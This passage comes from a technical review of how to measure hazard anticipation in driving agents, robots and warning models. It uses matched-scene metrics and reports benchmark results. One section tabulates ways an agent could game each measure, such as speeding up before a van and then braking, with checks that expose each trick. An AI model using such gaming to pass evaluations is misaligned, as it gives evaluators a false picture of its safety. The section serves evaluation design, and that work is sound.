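The fourth measure is the change in speed near a place that could hide a hazard. *A First Step toward the Understanding of Implicit Learning of Hazard Anticipation* describes an earlier simulator study in which experienced motorcyclists slowed down more than first-time riders around such places. However, differences in where drivers look don't always come with differences in speed. Yamani and colleagues compared three groups of drivers who looked at very different shares of the hazards but whose average speeds were not clearly different.

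The last measure is how much the agent loses when there is no hazard, for example in extra travel time, unnecessary questions or unfinished work. It has to cover scenes with an empty hiding place and scenes with no hiding place, because a good driver will lose a little time at a van that turns out to hide nobody.

### A worked example with a van and a flower bed

Suppose a car approaches at 10 m/s and slows to 6 m/s beside a van that could hide a child. In the matched scene, a low flower bed takes up the same space at the side of the road, and the car slows only to 9.5 m/s. Its anticipatory effect is the difference between the two reductions in speed:

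(10 − 6) − (10 − 9.5) = 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 m/s

The subtraction removes whatever slowing the car would do beside any object in that position. The table compares this car with three others.

| Car | Speed on approach | Slows for van | Slows for flower bed | Anticipatory effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 10 m/s | 4 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Slow everywhere | 5 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slows for any object | 10 m/s | 4 m/s | 4 m/s | 0 |
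| Never slows | 10 m/s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car that scores zero isn't necessarily dangerous. With the half-second delay, the car that always travels at 5 m/s can stop in about 4.1 m, so it would avoid a child who stepped out 5 m ahead. The selective car passes the van at 6 m/s and needs 5.25 m to stop, so it would just fail to do so in time unless it had already begun to brake. The anticipatory effect shows whether the car responds to the hiding place, but the tester still has to compare the car's speed with the safe speed there.

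The flower bed is an imperfect match for the van because it is lower, looks different and doesn't make the road feel as narrow. A car might therefore slow for the van without considering what could be behind it. A second matched scene could use the same van with a long fence beside it that keeps pedestrians off the road. If the car slows by 4 m/s there too, it is probably responding to the van's size or appearance.

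Luo and colleagues' control scenes keep the parked vehicle, so they show whether a car brakes unnecessarily but not whether it slows because of the vehicle. Their anticipation score also uses a fixed limit: a plan passes if its average speed is at most 4.5 m/s in the half-second when the expert would have finished slowing. LAW, a planner that barely moved, therefore got a perfect score. Running it without the parked vehicle would have shown whether its low speed was related to hidden pedestrians.

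### Checking what the agent is responding to

A positive effect shows that the agent behaves differently in the two scenes, but not why. Changing one thing at a time can rule out some explanations.

A good first test varies the likelihood of the hazard. Under the penalties given earlier, the delivery robot should leave the key behind in a building where 5% of doors are locked, call the porter where 30% are, and take the key without calling where 70% are. The robot needs some way to know which building it is in, such as a notice or its own past deliveries. If it calls in all three, it has learned a habit of calling regardless of the risk. A test that only counted calls would give that robot the highest score, although it makes the right choice in only one building.

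Removing cues one at a time shows which ones the agent relies on. If a car slows beside parked vans near a school, the tester can remove the vans, then put them back and remove the school signs. If the car still slows at the same spot with both the vans and the signs gone, it may have memorised the street. The tester should also check for accidental cues. If the car slows more when there is a hidden pedestrian than when there is none, it may be responding to a shadow or a flaw in the simulation.

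Unfamiliar hazards test whether what the agent learned generalizes. Taylor and colleagues tested drivers on five kinds of hazard that resembled those in the training program and six that differed but followed the same principles. Trained drivers beat untrained ones by 24 percentage points on the similar hazards and 16 points on the different ones. A designer who trained a self-driving car on children behind vans could test it on a cyclist behind a hedge or a car door that might open.

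Another check is to give the agent the answer. If a light on the door handle, visible from the far end of the corridor, reliably shows that the door is unlocked, the robot should stop calling the porter. Similarly, Gökbakan and colleagues' robot never learned to use its camera when it had the true maps. A robot that keeps calling may be following a routine, or it may not know what the light means, so the tester should first let it practise with the light. If the light is sometimes wrong, an occasional call is still sensible.

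Finally, the tester can change the porter's answer, as in the earlier test for useless looks. If the robot does the same thing whether the porter says "locked" or "open", its call counted as a question but didn't affect its decision.

### How an agent can game each measure

Training or selecting agents on any of these measures could produce agents that score well without anticipating anything. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. The table gives the easiest way to raise each score without anticipating, and a check that would reveal it.

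| Measure | Easy way to score well | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Looks or questions | Sweep the camera constantly, or start every task with the same question | Count looks in the matched scene, and change the answer |
| Lead time | Slow down or ask before there is any sign that it is needed | Measure lost time, and whether the question was useful |
| Uncertainty removed | Report more certainty than the evidence supports, or settle easy facts that don't matter | Score predictions of the fact that matters against the truth |
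| Change in speed | Speed up before each van, then brake | Compare speeds at the same point in both scenes |
| Loss without a hazard | Ignore hazards completely | Add the hazard and count collisions |

For example, a car that speeds up from 10 to 14 m/s before a van and then brakes back to 10 has slowed by 4 m/s, as much as the selective car, but it passes the van as fast as the car that never slows. Comparing its speed beside the van with its speed beside the flower bed would reveal this, as long as it doesn't speed up for the flower bed too.

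Slow cars can also get credit for arriving late, as in OnCue's tests with fixed timetables. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues' measure of safe responses doesn't count a run as a success if the car is more than 0.2 seconds behind the reference car when a hazard on a fixed timetable comes into view. This rule also denies credit to a car that slowed for a good reason, so it suits tests of reaction better than tests of foresight. A fairer test of foresight releases the hazard when the car reaches a set point.

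Slower cars gain another advantage if the tester calculates the last safe moment separately for each car. A car at 5 m/s can wait longer than one at 10 m/s, so if both look at the same moment, the slower car gets a longer lead time. The difference reflects a real benefit of driving slowly, but it means that lead time combines the effects of speed and early looking. The tester can separate them by also calculating the lead time for a reference car at a fixed speed.

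The tester should report at least the anticipatory effect, the collision rate when a hazard appears and the time lost when none does. It is better to report these separately than to add them together, because a combined score would let an agent make up for hitting children by saving time.

### Defining a behaviour as a number

Researchers who want to follow anticipation through training, or find out which experiences produced it, need a more formal definition. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

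m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of possible policies, and a larger value of m means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In their examples, m is usually an average over a fixed set of observations. To measure tailgating, for instance, they take moments when a car is close to the one in front and average the probability that the car behind does not slow down.

They also suggest contrasting how likely an action is after two different observations. Extending this to the van and the flower bed gives

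m(π) = average of π(slow | van scene) − average of π(slow | flower-bed scene)

where π(slow | scene) is the probability that the policy chooses to slow down. If a policy slows with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three van scenes, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in three flower-bed scenes, its score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A policy that always slows down scores zero, as does one that never does.

The tester can calculate this directly from the policy without running any episodes, so the result doesn't depend on chance events in a simulator. The tester can also calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would change the score. In principle, a researcher could then trace the behaviour to particular training experiences, though Rachum and colleagues propose such methods without testing them. They did track one behaviour during training, using six moments when a simulated car was about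 to turn or accelerate into another vehicle.

The main difficulty is choosing the observations. Rachum and colleagues give the example of overtaking. If the measure covers only moments when the next car is 20 m ahead, it will miss a policy that changes lanes at 10 m. Similarly, a measure of anticipation that covers only moments 30 m before the van could miss a car that slows at 15 m.

A policy may also behave oddly in situations it never encounters. A cautious car never passes a van at 15 m/s, so its network may produce nonsense for that observation, which would count against it. If an agent has a memory, each observation must also include what happened earlier. Otherwise, a robot that has already called the porter will seem to have skipped the check.

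Averaging over complete episodes avoids most of these problems. The measure is the expected value of sᵢ − fᵢ, where sᵢ is how much the car slows for the van in pair i and fᵢ is how much it slows for the flower bed. It is still a function of the policy, but the tester now has to run the agent many times to estimate it.

### How many runs are enough

Collisions with hidden hazards are too rare to measure by waiting for them. If an agent has no collisions in n independent encounters with a hazard, the tester can be 95% confident that its true collision rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a collision. If only one van in 10,000 hides a child who steps out, the agent would have to drive past about 30 million vans.

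Comparing two agents is harder still. If one collides in two of every 10,000 encounters and the other in one, a test needs about 235,000 encounters per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Testers can save most of this effort by adding hazards to a simulation. If a car hits 20% of the children it meets in the simulation, and one van in 10,000 on real roads hides a child, the car can be expected to hit one child for every 50,000 vans it passes. But the accuracy of this estimate depends on the figure for how often children appear, which may be unknown. Recordings of real traffic help little, because they contain so few usable conflicts with hidden hazards.

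Matched scenes need far fewer runs, because every pair provides a measurement even if no hazard appears. With the same chances of error, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

where d is the average effect that the tester wants to detect and s is the standard deviation of the effect between pairs. If s is 3 m/s, detecting an average effect of 0.5 m/s takes about 280 pairs. An effect of 3.5 m/s would show up in about six, though with so few pairs the tester would have to be lucky in choosing typical ones.

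These numbers hold only if the pairs are independent. If a tester runs 10,000 pairs on the same 20 streets, the results may depend on a few unusual corners. Luo and colleagues' 200 test scenarios came from only 20 street scenes. It is safer to treat each street as a unit when calculating the margin of error, such as by repeatedly drawing a random sample of streets and recalculating the average. Adding new streets will then usually reduce the margin more than adding more runs on the old ones.

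## What tests of trained agents have found

Most tests of trained agents measure reactions, because it is easier to put an obstacle in front of a car than to show that the car slowed for something it couldn't see. The results are mostly poor. Many driving models barely change their plans for a clearly visible pedestrian. The few tests in which pedestrians appear late suggest that the models tested don't slow down enough in advance to make up for their weak reactions.

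### Pedestrians and cars inserted into real scenes

Nikos Theodoridis and colleagues built *ReactBench-AD* from 4,273 recordings of real driving at 5 to 40 km/h. They edited each one to add a standing pedestrian, a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s or a stationary car. The added object blocks the recording car's actual path at the point its front bumper reached 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. Apart from the object and its shadow, the pictures are unchanged.

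Each model plans one path for the original scene and one for the edited scene, and the researchers score both paths against the inserted object. The original path shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object, so any difference between the scores comes from the object.

Four of the six models (Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive) build on a model that handles images and language, and the other two build on a video generator. The table shows the percentage of plans that were safe when the object was two seconds ahead, without and with it in view. A plan is safe if it causes no collision and, where the researchers had maps to check, stays on the road.

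| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 2.7 → 37.8 | 2.3 → 38.0 | 1.7 → 27.4 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 2.1 → 36.2 | 2.2 → 18.1 | 2.0 → 27.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.3 → 1.2 | 0.3 → 1.3 | 0.5 → 3.8 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 2.0 |
| DriveWAM | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 2.2 | 0.2 → 5.8 |
| SimWAM | 0.3 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 1.1 | 0.1 → 2.4 |

Even in the best case, 62% of plans were unsafe. The Alpamayo figures come from recordings that match the cameras those models trained with. On the recordings used for the other four models, which lacked some of those cameras, at least 67% of the Alpamayo models' plans were unsafe.

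A car has enough room to stop for an object that is two seconds ahead at its current speed. Stopping within that distance from speed v takes a deceleration of v/4. At 40 km/h that is 2.8 m/s², about a third of what a car can manage on a dry road. When the object was only half a second ahead, braking could not have prevented some collisions, but leaving those out hardly changed the results.

Some models barely reacted. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 35% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 cm on average. When the four weaker models hit something, they were going at most 2 km/h slower than if they had not seen it, while Alpamayo 1.5 was going up to 10 km/h slower.

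*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same by removing real pedestrians from recordings. It tested six driving models on 246 scenes, which it also replayed at higher speeds. In 787 cases, the plan a model made without seeing the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian went. When the model was shown the pedestrian, its plan moved and left at least half a metre more clearance in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

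Both tests score a single plan, but a car on the road keeps replanning and might brake a moment later. They are also only indirect evidence about anticipation, because the hazard is already visible when the model starts to plan. A model that won't brake for a pedestrian in front of it seems unlikely to slow for one who might be behind a van, but a model can learn one skill without the other. Luo and colleagues' retrained models learned to slow before parked vehicles but still rarely braked harder when the pedestrian appeared.

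### Models that name the hazard and drive on

A self-driving car that hits a visible pedestrian may have failed to detect the pedestrian or to predict the collision. It may also have given the collision too little weight, or never learned to brake in response.

Poor visibility explains little of what happened in *ReactBench-AD*. An ordinary object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the front-camera pictures. The two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian appeared, this text nearly always changed to mention the pedestrian and say to slow or stop, but most of the plans still didn't brake enough.

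The two models described a standing pedestrian as standing in the lane about equally often, in 60% and 56% of cases. But Alpamayo 1.5's speed at the end of its plan was 13.0 km/h lower than in its original plan, while Alpamayo 2's was only 7.7 km/h lower. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed instruction to stop immediately, Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of its plans still ended in a collision. None of the fixed texts they tried changed Alpamayo 2's share by more than 2.6 points.

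When the inserted car was stationary, the models noticed it but often misjudged what it was doing. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 usually wrote that it should keep its distance, which would be reasonable behind a moving car.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigated where Alpamayo 1.5 loses information about obstacles. They placed obstacles on simulated roads and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal representation of the camera images, whether an obstacle was there. The classifier scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet 58% of the model's plans ran into the obstacle.

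Replanning didn't solve the problem. In one simulation, the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo 1.5 could keep updating its plan as it approached. In the 24 scenes where it had to brake, it slowed by about 2 m/s and hit the stopped car in 13 of them.

Cercola and colleagues then added a program that nudges each plan, as the model generates it, towards stopping short of the obstacle. When the program was given the obstacle's exact position, the same model's plans hit nothing in those 24 scenes, so the model was capable of planning to brake. When the program used a position estimated from the model's own image representation, the share of plans that hit an obstacle fell from 65% to 12% on simulated roads new to the classifier.

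The model therefore had the information and was able to brake, but the information didn't reliably lead it to brake. A classifier can show that the information exists, but not that the model uses it. The automatic version also failed in a different simulator, where it had trouble telling a stopped car from a moving one even after retraining, so it isn't yet a fix that manufacturers could install.

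### Teaching a model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues tried to teach ReCogDrive to react. Reinforcement learning looked unpromising because it strengthens only behavior the model already produces. They had the model produce 32 plans for each of 300 dangerous scenes, and training would have strengthened a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes.

They wrote the right answers themselves instead. For each dangerous scene, a program kept the recorded path but changed the speed so that the car would stop a metre short of the object. If the car is moving at speed v and has a distance s to stop in, the target deceleration is

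min (v² / 2s, 8 m/s²)

These scenes made up a third of the training examples. In another third, the inserted object stood beside the path and the right answer was to drive on, so the model couldn't learn to brake whenever a picture looked edited. The rest were ordinary recordings. Training took 276 updates and changed only the part of the model that produces the plan.

Before this training, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by an average of 0.5 percentage points across all objects and distances. After training, the increase was 41.4 points. The model's score for ordinary driving fell slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0. With animals in the road, which the model had never trained on, the gain was 28.1 points.

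The researchers also used unedited pictures of real stationary vehicles 5 to 15 m ahead and changed only the speed reported to the model. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, so the model had not just learned to spot pasted-in objects. The part of the model that interprets images stayed the same throughout, which suggests that it already represented whether the road was blocked.

Standard training may have been making driving models react worse to emergencies. ReCogDrive was released in three versions, one from each stage of its training. At speeds below 20 km/h, seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead raised the share of safe plans by 10.4 percentage points in the first version, 4.9 in the second and 3.3 in the third, while the score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8. The planning component also changed between the first two stages, so the training data may not fully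 explain the decline. But emergencies are rare in those data, and a model can improve its score without getting better at handling them.

### Approaching too fast to react

When a pedestrian appears late, even a good reaction may fail. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving models, LEAD and SimLingo, on simulated streets. On 15 routes with hidden pedestrians or other road users, LEAD collided on 60% and SimLingo on 40%. On 10 routes with jaywalkers, the figures were 70% and 50%.

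In one of the jaywalking tests, a child ran across the road on a stormy night, and SimLingo and LEAD both hit the child for different reasons. The child became visible to SimLingo 0.65 seconds before the car hit at 35.9 km/h, or about 10 m/s. At that speed a car covers 6.5 m in 0.65 seconds and needs 6.25 m to stop on a dry road, even with an instant reaction, so SimLingo would have had to slow down before the child appeared to have much chance of stopping in time. LEAD had 1.2 seconds and might have avoided the collision with a better reaction, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h.

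*CoSel* (2026) describes a driving system that also receives reports from a roadside sensor. The system had 11 collisions in 40 simulated tests in which a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstruction. Nine were in the 18 tests where the pedestrian entered the lane about a second after becoming visible, which was less time than the car needed to stop from its approach speed. The system usually avoided a collision when it had time to react, but it didn't approach slowly enough to ensure that it had time.

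### Noticing everyday dangers

Language models that watch for danger on somebody's behalf often fail by warning too early or about the wrong thing. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Proactive Safety Bench, a set of 416 scenarios that AI models generated and people checked. The scenarios consist of 128 picture sequences and 288 written logs of somebody's day. Each ends before an accident, when the person might be about to eat wild mushrooms, for example. The model has instructions to act as a reminder assistant, but nobody asks it a question.

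The researchers tested 36 models. One of the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the danger 71% of the time in pictures and 64% in text. It was also inconsistent. Over 16 attempts at each scenario, it missed 45% of the dangers in pictures and 55% of those in text at least once.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably apply it. The models they checked recognised more than 80% of the safety facts when asked about them directly. For dangers that two of the models had missed, the researchers supplied the relevant safety rule and asked whether anyone was breaking it. The models then identified the violation in 68% to 93% of cases. But every scenario contained a danger, so the test can't show how often the same question would produce a false alarm.

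Later work suggests that this could be a serious problem. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sports to Safety*, showed models sports videos that stopped at the first sign of an accident, along with safe videos that stopped during vigorous movement. When asked whether there was any danger, Doubao-Seed-1.8 gave warnings for 88% of both kinds. When asked only to describe the situation, it gave warnings for 59% of the accident videos and 13% of the safe ones. Asking about danger produced more warnings, but the model no longer warned more often about the accident videos. Yuan and colleagues' question was harder to answer by guessing, because the model had to explain how somebody was breaking a particular rule.

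*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Proactive Safety Bench, includes safe videos and penalises badly timed warnings. It tested 13 models on 740 videos of driving, healthcare, daily life and factories. A warning counts as well timed if it comes after the first visible sign of danger and at least a second before the accident. The table gives the results for two models on the 481 videos that contain a danger.

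| Model | Any warning at least a second before | First warning well timed | Well timed with the right cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6% | 30.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.2% | 28.1% | 14.3% |

Gemini had the best result of any model, at 20.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least one warning in 82% of the driving videos that contained no danger. In the driving videos that did contain a danger, 90% of Gemini's first warnings and 72% of Claude's came too early.

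Under these rules, a sensible warning that a parked van might hide a child would count as too early, because no danger is visible yet. The benchmark therefore measures how promptly a model reacts to visible signs, and it counts some real anticipation as a mistake. Still, a model that warns during most ordinary drives isn't showing much foresight. The scores date from spring 2026, and HiL-Bench's results show how much newer models can improve on a related skill within a year.

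Models that monitor tasks in text also tend to interrupt too soon. *PASTABench* (2026) tested 16 of them on when to step in. The best model chose the right moment 40.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro interrupted too early in more than 60% of cases.

### Mice that wait and agents that don't

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared a reinforcement-learning agent with mice, which are naturally careful. Eight thirsty mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any mouse it caught. The agent, TDMPC-2, had to cross a simulated copy of the arena. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 if the robot caught it. It could detect the robot only when nothing blocked its view.

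The mice reached the water without being caught in 86% of runs, and the agent succeeded in about 80%. Around 70% of the mice's routes followed the walls, and the mice often paused near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot. The agent headed straight for the goal and never followed the walls. A GPT-4 agent did much the same in a small number of trials, although it wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal".

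In one of two changes to the training, the researchers made the penalty for being caught 200 times larger whenever the program replayed an experience of being caught. Reducing the chance of capture by one percentage point is worth about 0.02 with the original penalty and about 2 with the larger one, which is twice the reward for reaching the goal. The agent began to use more varied routes and to follow walls, but it still didn't wait.

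The other change lowers the value of any situation in which the agent's estimates for its possible actions differ widely. The agent learns to predict

r + γ [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Varₐ Q(s′, a)]

where r is the reward, Q(s′, a) is the estimated value of action a in the next state s′, π(s′) is the action the agent would choose there, and α sets the size of the penalty. The table shows the effect of both changes together.

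| Measure | Mice | Original agent | Changed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting at the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with places the mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |

The formula doesn't reward information, although Han and colleagues describe the new behaviour as information gathering. The estimates differ most where the choice of action matters most, whether or not the agent is uncertain, so the agent may be waiting only to avoid risky places. Changing what it sees while it waits would help test this. The overlap with the mice also measures only which places the agent visited, so a closer match doesn't necessarily make the agent safer.

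Rushing may have been optimal under the original agent's reward. Suppose that every run ends in either the goal or a capture, and that the mice's extra care explains their higher success rate. The agent's strategy is then worth (0.80 − 0.20)γ^7.1, and the mice's is worth (0.86 − 0.14)γ^14. Rushing scores higher if the discount factor γ is below about 0.974, so an agent with such a discount factor could know the danger perfectly well and still have no reason to wait.

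### Why agents act late

The results suggest different causes in different agents. For each cause, the table lists what a tester could change to check for it and the evidence so far.

| Possible cause | Change that should help | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't perceive the hazard | Give it a clearer or earlier view | Good for hidden pedestrians, weak for the objects in *ReactBench-AD* |
| It doesn't infer what will happen | Tell it what the hazard is doing | Stationary cars described as moving, and video warnings with the wrong cause |
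| It doesn't value the future enough | Raise the penalty for harm, or discount less | The agent in the arena, which grew more careful when capture counted for more |
| It hasn't learned the action | Show it examples of the right response | ReCogDrive, and partly Alpamayo, which could brake but didn't connect braking to the hazard |

A tester could work through them with the delivery robot. If the robot keeps arriving at a locked door without the key, the tester can first let it read the state of the lock directly. If the robot then fetches the key, it was missing information. If it doesn't, the tester can check whether its memory records that the locked door will block its way. If that is recorded, the tester can work out whether going back for the key would earn more reward after discounting, and change the reward if it wouldn't. If fetching the key would already earn more reward and the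 robot still leaves without it, the robot probably needs demonstrations.

The causes are harder to separate in models that learned by copying human drivers. These models have no reward for a tester to adjust, and examples of braking could teach them both that collisions matter and how to avoid them. Several causes can also overlap. Ma and colleagues found that LatentDriver typically didn't brake at all in the cyclist tests where it escaped with a shorter warning but crashed with a longer one. It may never have learned to brake, or the cyclist may have been outside its narrow input.

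The cause matters because the wrong remedy can have no effect. A better camera wouldn't help Alpamayo with a pedestrian it has already described in writing. Training in emergency braking wouldn't have helped SimLingo much in the storm, because it was already going too fast when it could first see the child.
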